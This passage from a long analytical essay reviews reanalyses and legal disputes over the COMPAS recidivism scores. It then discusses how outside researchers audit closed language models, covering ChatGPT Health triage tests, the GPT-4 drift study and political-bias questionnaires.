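If the model's reliance were entirely on race and not on sex, a value of 1.56 would correspond to a racial gap between similar defendants slightly larger than the model's typical error. The reference model's 1.09 would correspond to a gap of about 0.4 of a typical error, close to what Rudin and colleagues' figures imply for the general score. The range therefore allows for either no racial gap or a large one.

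The range applies to COMPAS itself only if at least one accurate model in the family relies on race and sex as heavily as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. COMPAS has no race input, so in practice the stand-ins are the questionnaire answers, which outsiders could not see. Fisher and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the true relation was more curved than any model in the family. The intervals were reliable under moderate curvature but failed under strong curvature, mostly because the family no longer contained a suitable model.

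A low reliance on race would not show that the score is racially unbiased either. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior misdemeanour convictions can be both a reasonable predictor and a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. Their method counts the whole effect of prior offences as reliance on an acceptable variable.

### Building an imitation of COMPAS

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a transparent model, which they call a mimic, to predict COMPAS scores from the variables in ProPublica's file. The mimic adds up one fitted curve per variable, so it does not have to assume that age has a linear effect or group ages into bins. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same kind, on the same people, to predict who reoffended. If the mimic adds more risk for some group than the second model does, COMPAS may be overstating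 that group's risk.

The method worked on scores whose construction was known. The mimic recovered all three weights (3, 1 and 1) of a simple weapons-risk score. For a Chicago police score, Tan and colleagues deliberately included eight variables that the police said they did not use, and the mimic gave those eight no weight.

For COMPAS, the number of prior offences had nearly the same effect in both models. But the mimic added more risk for Black defendants and for women, and less for white defendants, than the record of reoffending supported.

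The comparison avoids the problem that undermined both 2016 regressions, because it doesn't hold one noisy measure fixed while comparing the other. In the earlier two-group example, the groups' average scores and average outcomes both differ by 1 point, so subtracting one gap from the other gives zero, the right answer for a neutral score. The result on race therefore lends some support to ProPublica's claim, made without coefficients, that Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. But the result depends on putting scores and outcomes on a common scale. Tan and colleagues judged that the COMPAS score already rose in a straight line with the log odds of reoffending, so they did not adjust it.

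The mimic model imitated the COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of 2.0 points on the 1-to-10 scale. If scores were spread evenly over the scale, an error of that size would leave about half of their variance unexplained. A linear model had a typical error of 2.1 points, and a random forest, which can fit far more complicated patterns, had an error of 2.0. Because the three models performed so similarly, the form of the COMPAS formula could not be determined from the scores.

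More data would not have helped much. Adding 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues suspected missing inputs and devised a test for them. If the file lacks something that affects both the score and reoffending, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they studied.

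Rudin and colleagues thought an additive model like this probably had the right form, but called the analysis "not valid because there are many unmeasured features". For example, the mimic's age curve will include part of the effect of any missing survey answers that correlate with age. This is a sound objection to treating the mimic as a copy of the formula, but a weaker one to comparing the two models, because a missing answer that raises both the score and the chance of reoffending distorts both models in the same direction.

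The mimic gave people listed as 18 or 19 a low risk, whereas in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction the age term is highest for the youngest defendants. An error in ProPublica's data may partly explain the difference. According to Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 rather than the date of assessment. The assessments took place in 2013 and 2014, so the listed ages are about 15 to 39 months too high. Anyone listed as 18 was still a minor when assessed, and such defendants may be unusual in other ways. The error also means that ProPublica's youngest age group, "under 25", includes only people who were under about 22 to 24 when assessed, depending on the assessment date.

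### The extra reoffenders

Barenstein, a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, plotted the number of people in ProPublica's file by assessment date. Court records ended on 1 April 2016, so a file of two-year outcomes should contain nobody assessed after 1 April 2014. The file contained 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended.

The cause was ProPublica's rule for inclusion, which required either two years outside jail and prison or a new offence within two years. Someone assessed in October 2014, 18 months before the records end, is included as a reoffender if charged with a new offence in 2015, but is left out if they stay out of trouble, because the records end before two years have passed. Reoffenders make up between 35% and 38% of the people in the file who were assessed in each quarter from the start of 2013 through the first quarter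 of 2014. They make up 99% of those assessed in the second quarter of 2014 and 100% of those assessed later.

Barenstein removed everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, which left 6,216 people. The overall base rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the other measures varied, as the next table shows. The table's percentages come from Barenstein's counts for each race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
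|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-risk label: share who reoffended | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rate could not change, because the correction removed only reoffenders. The false negative rate barely changed, because 62% of the 998 extra reoffenders had the higher-risk label, against 63% of the rest. The predictive values did change, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. The extra reoffenders had made the higher-risk label look more accurate than it was, and the low-risk label less accurate.

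Barenstein checked the cut-off by moving it back to January 2014, to allow for time people had spent in jail or prison, and got a base rate of 36.3%. A survival analysis of the larger file, without the faulty rule, put the share who had reoffended after two years at 34%.

ProPublica's data had been public for three years by then, and both Northpointe, in its 2016 reply, and Flores and colleagues had used the faulty file. Barenstein also listed problems that remain unexplained or uncorrected. ProPublica left out the last 756 people in its numbering, many of whom it could have followed for two years, and the county's own data contain oddly few assessments for June and July 2013. A defendant who moved to another state or died might count as someone who did not reoffend.

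### Arrests as a measure of offending

Removing the surplus reoffenders makes the file a better record of new charges, but not of new offences. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the error in using arrests to measure offending is related to race. It cites research finding that arrest rates vary with race even for violent crime, where some researchers had treated them as an unbiased measure.

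The corrected figures can be used to estimate roughly how much recording bias would change the verdict. If the authorities were 12% more likely to detect and charge a Black reoffender than a white one, regardless of score, the corrected predictive values of 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants would correspond to equal rates of actual reoffending. If the difference in detection were any larger, the higher-risk label would overstate Black defendants' risk by Northpointe's own measure. It would take a difference of about 42% to explain the whole gap in base rates.

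The same bias can affect the inputs. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". In her experience, three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had lived in the city, but they suggested that a white man was "really bad news". If a score treats the two records alike, it will overstate the Black man's risk, and an audit that controls for prior arrests will miss this error.

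Bao and colleagues also question whether two years was the right period. A judge deciding on pretrial release needs to know what may happen before the case closes. Once it has closed, a new arrest calls for a new assessment, so ProPublica counted some events that a pretrial score should not have to predict. This criticism applies to Broward County's use of the tool more than to the audit, because Northpointe built the general score to predict offences over two years.

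Detention also leaves a gap in the data, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. If high scores lead to detention, high-scoring defendants will be underrepresented among those with known outcomes, which can make a score look less accurate than it is.

Critics objected mainly to the use of ProPublica's file as a benchmark. Computer scientists had been testing new fairness methods on it as though it recorded crime accurately. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in such work, says that the file drew attention to an important problem but has several limitations as a general benchmark. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) proposes a way to measure the bias that unequal arrest rates introduce and applies it to four risk tools in use.

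### Returns to the dispute since 2024

Recent reanalyses have mostly repeated one side's calculation or the other's. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) finds similar accuracy for African Americans and everyone else but unequal error rates, and supports ProPublica's conclusion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate the racial bias in the data at 12% to 19%, depending on which of three causal methods they use. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three lack the same questionnaire answers.

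In *The COMPAS case*, a 2025 paper on teaching the dispute to computing students, Rodà examines each side's arguments and rejects ProPublica's use of false positive rates as fallacious. In Rodà's counterexample, a program labels 20 people as high risk in each of two groups of 100, and is wrong about 5 of the 20 in each group. In the Green group 40 people reoffend, and in the Purple group 20 do. The false positive rate is therefore 8.3% for Greens (5 of the 60 who did not reoffend) and 6.25% for Purples (5 of 80), although the program wrongly labels the same number of people as high risk in both groups.

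The example is correct, but it does not resemble Broward County. The program misses 25 of the 40 Green reoffenders and 5 of the 20 Purple ones, so the group with more reoffenders has the higher rate of both errors. COMPAS, by contrast, had a higher false positive rate but a lower false negative rate for Black defendants. Rodà also suggests that the higher false positive rate for Black defendants reflects a smaller number of non-reoffenders rather than more false positives. But in the corrected data, 26% of all Black defendants got the higher-risk label and did not reoffend, against 16% of all white defendants. That difference accounts for more of the gap in false positive rates than the difference in base rates.

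Rodà's objection to Northpointe is better founded. The higher-risk label was right for 65% of the men who had it and 52% of the women, so the company's preferred measure shows a much larger gap by sex than by race. These figures come from the uncorrected file, but Barenstein found that correcting it left the pattern by sex much the same.

Some later work on the case does not reflect the 2019 correction. Rodà and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both use the original error table, and the latter says of ProPublica and Northpointe that "both were right". *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) points out incomplete follow-up and studies the time until reoffending, but it says ProPublica found unequal errors "despite similar reoffending rates". The recorded rates differed by 12 percentage points, or 13 after the correction.

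Variation between trained models is another reason for caution about benchmarks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data have "radically different" error rates for the same groups. A researcher who trains one model on this data and reports its fairness may therefore be reporting a chance result of that training run. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. These models predict reoffending rather than imitate the COMPAS score, so the small gap is not evidence about the scores that Broward County used.

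### Which of the 2016 conclusions survive

ProPublica's central finding still holds after Barenstein's correction. Black defendants who faced no new charges were still about twice as likely as white ones to have the higher-risk label, and white reoffenders were still more likely to have the low-risk label. Bao and colleagues' criticism limits what the finding means, because these are errors in predicting recorded charges.

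The corrected counts weaken Northpointe's claim that the label was about equally reliable for both races. The gap in positive predictive value grows from 4 percentage points to 6. Chance could explain the original gap, though only just, but a gap as large as the corrected one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The label was still right more often for Black defendants, which runs against ProPublica's complaint. The corrected counts also weaken the company's claim to accuracy, because more than half of the white defendants with the higher-risk label did not reoffend.

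The corrected data support only part of one of ProPublica's arguments. ProPublica had compared the share of each race labelled higher-risk with the share who reoffended, and concluded that COMPAS labelled too many Black defendants and too few white ones. In the corrected data, 57% of Black defendants had the label and 43% reoffended, compared with 32% and 30% of white defendants. The excess among Black defendants is larger than ProPublica thought, and there is no longer a shortage among white defendants.

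The violent-score file has the same fault, so the share of people "predicted to commit violent crimes" who went on to do so is probably lower than the 20% ProPublica reported. Barenstein did not recalculate this figure.

The error has little or no effect on results that do not depend on the proportion of reoffenders. The curve that shows how well the score ranks defendants is almost identical before and after the correction, so the AUCs of about 0.7 need little revision. Flores and colleagues' odds ratios should also change little, because extra reoffenders who resemble the others raise everyone's odds by a similar factor. ProPublica's survival model used the larger file, so the error did not affect it. The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues require only unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, and the corrected data have both.

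The surplus reoffenders barely affect the race coefficient of 0.477, since ProPublica's regression already included later reoffending as a variable. The rival models are still a reason to doubt the coefficient, because a model that gives race no role can predict the violent score nearly as well as one that gives race a substantial role, and every imitation of the general score leaves much of that score unexplained.

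## 2016 to 2024: what the company disclosed and what would have settled the dispute

Northpointe could have answered several open questions about its scores from its own files. Between 2016 and 2024 it released some of the relevant information, mostly in reply to critics. In 2021 a federal court made it hand over the formulas for both disputed scores, on terms that kept them from the public.

### The formula in instalments

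Northpointe left the weights out of both its 2012 manual and the outline of the formula it gave ProPublica the day before publication. The reporters learned from the outline that their regression lacked two inputs, education and employment, but it was too late to look for the data, and they could not tell how much either input counted.

The company's July 2016 critique was mainly statistical, but it also listed seven inputs, including an arrest rate. An auditor can use such a list to identify the inputs but still needs to know how to measure them.

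The next disclosure came in January 2018. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had reported in *Science Advances* that a rule using only age and number of prior convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 inputs. equivant replied that most of the 137 items measure needs and are not used in the risk assessment, which has six inputs. The correction was fair, but "six inputs" makes the assessment sound simpler than it is, because a subscale counts as one input however many answers it combines. The vocational/educational subscale alone combines twelve. equivant did not name the six inputs in its reply, so readers could not tell which of the seven inputs from 2016 it had dropped or merged.

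equivant also suspected that the two-input rule looked accurate only because Dressel and Farid had developed and tested it on the same data. That is a weak objection, since a rule with two inputs has little room to overfit thousands of records. The company then welcomed the finding of equal accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. But if two facts about a person predict as well as the secret formula, a competitor who copied the formula would gain no accuracy from it.

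The company's description of the manual's equation as informal came from Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who replied for Northpointe in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2020 to the article on the age curve. Rudin and colleagues answered that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation literally, as they had done themselves. They suggested that the correct version might look like this, in the notation used earlier:

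> V = (f(A) × −w) + (g(F) × −w) + (H × w) + (E × w) + (N × w)

Here f and g are unpublished transformations of current age and age at first arrest. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe also said in this exchange that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. This was probably its most useful disclosure to an auditor, because a logistic regression adds its terms together, as the reconstruction of the age curve had assumed. That assumption could still be wrong if the inputs include an arrest rate.

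Rudin and colleagues added that the company was "trying to make their model public under patent", which they called a big change. In principle, a patent would have suited both sides. An applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and in return can stop others from using it, normally for twenty years. A trade secret has no time limit, but it doesn't protect against a rival who works out the formula independently. But a patent on a scoring method need not list the weights in a particular product. The plan had not ended the secrecy a year later, when Northpointe was defending its formulas in court as trade secrets.

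In 2024 the company published *Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument*. *Case Study*, a teaching exercise from the City University of New York, describes this document as the company's account of why it considers the instrument fair. On an undated web page, *Risk/Needs Assessments*, equivant says that no calculation in the software uses race and that researchers have "debunked" the claims of bias. The first claim does not address inputs that differ between racial groups, and the second overstates what Flores and colleagues found. The page also lists "known association with other criminals" among the factors COMPAS considers. None of the subscales that outsiders have matched to the two disputed scores covers associates, so this factor probably belongs to the needs assessment. If so, the page blurs the distinction between the risk scores and the needs assessment, which the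 company had accused Dressel and Farid of missing.

### The formulas in court

The fullest disclosure was involuntary and came through a lawsuit. In 2018, people serving life sentences in New York for crimes they had committed as minors sued the state's parole commissioners. They alleged that the commissioners relied on COMPAS without knowing whether it counted youth against the person being scored. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and serving a sentence for a crime he had committed as a young teenager. He had a high score for felony violence, and the board had refused him parole three times. The reconstructed age term for the violent score suggests how much age could matter. Being 26 instead of 46 adds about 1.1 raw points, which is more than the width of the medium band in the composite norm group.

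In February 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to produce its norm group data and the regression models for the general and violent scores. A later order in the case, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), describes the conditions. Only eight named lawyers could read the material, nobody could file it publicly, and an expert could see it only if Northpointe consented or the court overruled its objection. The lawyers could not interpret the models themselves and chose Cynthia Rudin as their expert.

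Northpointe objected that these were its "most proprietary" documents and that showing them to Rudin would threaten its existence. Rudin had said in a lecture that someone should put the company out of business. Northpointe called this a "vendetta" and argued that Rudin was as dangerous to it as a direct competitor.

The magistrate judge, Judith McCarthy, found the remarks troubling but rejected the argument. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the court's orders. The secrets were specific values, which an expert is unlikely to reveal by accident. Any harm to Northpointe would be financial, so a court could usually remedy it with an injunction or damages. In September 2021 McCarthy allowed Rudin to read the documents, but only on paper. Rudin could not copy, scan or "manipulate" them, had to destroy any notes afterwards, and could not use the information in other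 work.

These terms would let Rudin compare the published age curve with the real one, but would not let her tell anyone the result or correct the article. They would also make it hard to analyse norm data on thousands of people, which requires a computer file. The documents could not explain the racial gap in Broward County either, because they did not include that county's questionnaires.

The lawsuit has produced no public finding on how COMPAS treats youth. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the court told the parties in February 2023 to discuss a settlement, and they were in mediation that May. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

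### The case for secrecy

Northpointe argues that a rival could copy its formula without paying to develop one. In civil cases, courts usually handle this risk with a protective order, under which the other side's lawyers and experts can see a secret but face punishment if they reveal it. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the defence lawyer Rebecca Wexler argued that criminal courts should do the same. She acknowledged that such orders can fail. When a federal judge ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its recipe, the company conceded some disputed facts instead of complying.

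Some vendors do business without full secrecy. The vendor of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, offers defendants access to the source code under a protective order and claims 54% of the US market. The program's developer told Wexler that the business depends more on training and support than on the code. One firm's success in another field doesn't prove that Northpointe would survive disclosure, but Northpointe also sells much more than an equation, including a questionnaire, a needs assessment and the software that runs them.

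Secrecy also protects the company's research from the scrutiny that ProPublica's received. Outsiders found faults in ProPublica's age variable and two-year sample because ProPublica had published its data and code. Rudin and colleagues point out that some academic papers cited in support of COMPAS use formulas or data that outsiders cannot check.

Jackson and Mendoza replied that critics had overlooked how much the company does disclose. They wrote that every client agency already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes" and guidelines for use. Rudin and colleagues answered that this gives access to the agency, not to the person being scored. Jackson and Mendoza's claim is also hard to reconcile with Northpointe's position in court that disclosing the weights would threaten its existence. If every client already had the weights, showing them to one more person under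 a court order could hardly do that. Severson, who was evaluating COMPAS for a client jail, described the weights as proprietary.

"Full access" may have meant only that agencies know the inputs and can run the software. That is query access, which is enough to recover a formula this simple. Changing one input at a time would reveal each weight and the shape of the age terms. A client could therefore work out the formula within days, unless its contract forbids this or the software hides the raw score. This kind of secrecy hinders defendants much more than competitors with a cooperative client, who could get around it fairly easily.

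### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had already challenged the secrecy. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process, in part because COMPAS counted his sex against him. He could not show how COMPAS treated sex because Northpointe would not disclose it.

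In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, within certain limits. It reasoned that the score is only advice, which a judge is free to discount. The court also required every pre-sentence report that contains a score to include a written warning, which must state, among other things, that the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

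The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, found it ironic that the court relied on the judge to correct for the score's limitations, since the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Suppose a judge believes that a 19-year-old deserves extra caution. The score has already added points for youth, but the judge has only a warning that this information is missing. Without knowing how many points were added, the judge may count the defendant's age twice.

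Loomis's own question was how much his sex had affected his scores, and a small disclosure would have answered it for the court without revealing any weights. The manual's equation for the violent score has no term for sex, but agencies can rank a person against a norm group of one sex or of both. Northpointe could have confirmed that its other formulas have no term for sex either, and the agency could have named the norm group it used and ranked Loomis's raw score against the others.

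### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez got further than Loomis without the company's help. At 16, he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. In July 2016, after 26 years in prison, he was refused release by a New York parole board. The board cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, which is separate from the general and violent scores, although he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction.

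Rodríguez traced the score to question 19 of New York's version, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked yes. The software counts the official disciplinary record separately, so question 19 adds only the evaluator's impression. He found that some men with recent violent incidents had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked no.

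Wexler published two accounts of the case in 2017, which differ on what Rodríguez could prove. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, in the New York Times, reports that he could not explain the effect of the error without knowing the weights. The longer Washington Monthly account describes how he got around this by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When another man was reassessed, only that answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

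The second man's reassessment was in effect a query that changed a single input. It is strong evidence that question 19 mattered a great deal, but it doesn't establish that Rodríguez's score would have fallen as far, because the effect of one answer on a decile score depends on where the person's other answers place them.

The evidence persuaded a rehabilitation coordinator, who agreed in writing that the answer should change, but Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score. This time the board granted him parole. Secrecy had made the error much harder to demonstrate, but the score stayed wrong because the prison did not recalculate it. Publishing the weights would not have exposed the error either, because the mistake was in a box the evaluator ticked.

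### The least that would have been enough

The age term was the contested point that needed the least disclosure to settle. Northpointe could have published the raw points its formula assigns at each current age and each age at first arrest, along with its definition of the arrest rate. Analysts could then have checked the reconstructed curve and adjusted for age as the formula does. A rerun of ProPublica's regression with a flexible age term is also missing, but it requires nothing from the company.

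The role of race proxies requires the questionnaires, which contain private information about defendants and their families. Even releasing only the subscale totals would give away the formula. If the transformations are known, the violent score has six unknowns, namely five weights and a constant, so the inputs and raw scores of six sufficiently different people would be enough to solve for them. An independent examiner could protect both secrets by rescoring the Broward County records under supervision:

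1. Run the original answers through the software and check that the results match the recorded scores.
2. Measure the gap in raw scores between Black and white defendants of the same age and criminal record.
3. Give everyone the same answers on work, schooling and drugs, run the software again, and measure the gap once more.

If the gap were 0.20 raw points in the second step and 0.03 in the third, the answers on work, schooling and drugs would account for 0.17 points. If the gap hardly changed between the two steps, the examiner would look next at how the software counts criminal record. The examiner could publish these figures without releasing anyone's answers or any of the software's weights.

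The company's files would help least with the outcome data. Better court records could fill in the missing follow-up data, and records from other states could show who had moved or died, but neither would reveal offences the police never detected. Rudin and colleagues note that the relation between age and crime has changed in many parts of the United States, so even if Northpointe published everything, auditors would need new outcome data to check whether the formula's age term still fits.

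| Contested point | Least disclosure that would settle it | Who could provide it | Could disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age term | Raw points for each current age and age at first arrest, and the definition of the arrest rate | Northpointe | Yes |
| Role of race proxies | Supervised rescoring of the Broward County records | Northpointe and the county | Yes, for which inputs cause the gap; no, for whether a score should use them |
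| Input errors | The person's own answers, and a new score after any correction | The agency | Yes, one person at a time |
| Choice of fairness measure | None | Nobody | No |
| Outcome data | Complete follow-up records, including moves, deaths and time in custody | Courts, jails and other states | Yes, for new charges; no, for undetected offences |

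## 2023 to 2026: contested outside tests of closed language models

ProPublica could not choose the inputs to COMPAS, so it needed a regression, with disputed age bins, to separate the effect of race from the effects of age and criminal record. Auditors of closed language models such as ChatGPT usually have query access, so they can send two prompts that are identical except for a person's race and compare the answers. Age cannot explain a difference, because it is the same in both prompts.

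Since 2023 researchers have tested closed models for declining quality, political bias and unsafe medical advice. Critics have mostly objected to the researchers' prompts and to how they scored the answers, and have seldom disputed their arithmetic.

### Changing one detail at a time

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within a week, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York had tested it with matched prompts (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote up 30 medical cases twice each, once with symptoms alone and once with test results added, and made 16 versions of each of the 60 descriptions, or vignettes. The versions differed in the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, in whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in whether the patient faced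 an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. In every prompt, the team instructed the service to choose one of four levels of urgency, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

In one case, a 27-year-old reported having thought about taking a lot of pills. When the case included only symptoms, all 16 responses came with a banner linking to a suicide hotline. When normal laboratory results were added, none did, although the danger to the patient was the same. The effect of adding the results is clear without a statistical model.

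The result for race was much less clear. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. For one diabetic patient, the recommendation was not urgent enough in 4 of the 8 versions that described him as Black and 1 of the 8 that described him as white. Even with matched prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.7 points would need nearly 3,000 responses per group, treating each response as independent. An auditor with query access can write more vignettes to get them, whereas ProPublica could not add defendants to the Broward County records.

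The experiment also tested the effect of a reassuring remark from a friend or relative. In the 30 vignettes where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, although the share of responses that shifted only quadrupled. They add that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, which is close to an even split. The remark made the recommendations less stable, but the evidence that it made them less cautious is weak.

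Tests with matched prompts address a narrower question than the one ProPublica and Northpointe disputed. Changing only a defendant's race would not have changed a COMPAS score, but answers to questions about work, schooling and drugs could still have raised Black defendants' scores. Similarly, changing only a patient's race in a prompt cannot reveal differences in how real patients describe their symptoms.

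### What query access leaves hidden

A prompt sent to ChatGPT tests the whole product, and the language model is only one part of it. The vendor usually puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message and may add filters that check incoming and outgoing messages. When the hotline banner disappeared, the Mount Sinai team could tell that the laboratory results had caused the change, but not which part of the product had reacted to them. The vendor can also change any of these parts without announcing it.

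COMPAS always gives the same score for the same answers. A language model's responses to the same prompt generally vary, because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, though some remains even at zero. An auditor therefore has to repeat each prompt. If a model gives a dangerous response 10% of the time, an auditor who asks five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it.

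Models may also decline to answer. When researchers put 100 sensitive questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, the March version answered 21 directly and the June version only 5. An auditor who compared the tone of those answers would be comparing answers to different sets of questions.

Other weaknesses come from how auditors write the prompts and grade the answers. When there are thousands of free-text answers, auditors often use another language model to grade them, and it makes errors of its own.

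### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was getting worse. On 13 July Peter Welinder of OpenAI wrote in a post, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber" (reported by The Decoder). He suggested that people were noticing faults they had missed before because they were using the model more. Days later, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) presented figures that seemed to prove the users right.

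OpenAI offered customers dated copies of its models, called snapshots, from March and June. Chen and colleagues asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The test therefore could not distinguish a loss of mathematical ability from a change in the usual answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They then gave the snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of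 GPT-4 nearly always answered that these were prime too, while the June version nearly always answered that they were composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could do the task.

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composites of their own. On the larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which still looks like a substantial decline. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the new totals imply these results for the composites:

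| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites (implied) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version did far better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's. This is probably because the revised paper drew its composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Anyone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test without doing any division. A score of 84% is therefore weak evidence of an ability to test for primes, though the match with the March score does not prove that the model relied on last digits. The same two snapshots show a collapse, a moderate decline or no ability to begin with, depending on which numbers go into the test.

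The responses support Narayanan and Kapoor's reading. The March version wrote 821 characters on average and listed the divisors to check, but in the examples they examined, it asserted the result without doing the divisions. The June version wrote about 4 characters, usually just its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which comes from months of expensive initial training, and its behaviour, which a vendor adjusts often and cheaply. The two versions behaved very differently, but the prime test gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability.

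A second result in the paper reversed under a different scoring rule. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March solutions and 10% of the June ones. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected anything that was not pure code. After the researchers removed the marks, the success rate was about 50% for the March version and 70% for the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the drop came from the formatting, but wrong that the test ignored whether the code was correct, since the judge also ran it against test cases. The original score still measured a real problem, because the prompt had asked for code only and software that expected pure code would have stopped working.

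The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger issue. Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

Users made similar complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and this time the vendor confirmed them. Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints to three changes in March and April, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison 2026). Neither the model's weights nor the programming interface that outside developers use had changed. An auditor who repeated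 the 2023 method of comparing model versions through that interface would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problem.

### Which way ChatGPT leans

Studies of political bias face a harder problem than studies of prime numbers, because there is no agreed correct answer. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, tried to avoid having to define one. They used the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (3), with no neutral option. Their method had four steps:

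1. Ask ChatGPT to respond to the statements without giving it any role.
2. Ask it to respond as a Democrat would, and then as a Republican would.
3. Repeat each round 100 times with the statements in random order, and average the responses to each statement.
4. Use a regression to measure how closely the default averages follow each set of role-played averages.

ChatGPT's default answers resembled those it gave when imitating a Democrat. In the versions for Brazil and the United Kingdom, they resembled those it gave when imitating supporters of Lula and the Labour Party. Repeating the questions dealt well with the random variation in ChatGPT's answers. Because Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT with itself, they also did not have to rely on the questionnaire's own method of placing people on a political map.

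But the comparison is valid only if ChatGPT imitates Democrats and Republicans accurately. The correlation can also be strong when the leaning is slight. Suppose the imitation Democrat's averages on three statements are 3, 0 and 3, and the default averages are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6. The default responses are almost evenly split on every statement, yet they correlate perfectly with the Democrat's. Only the slope of the regression, 0.07, shows how small the leaning is.

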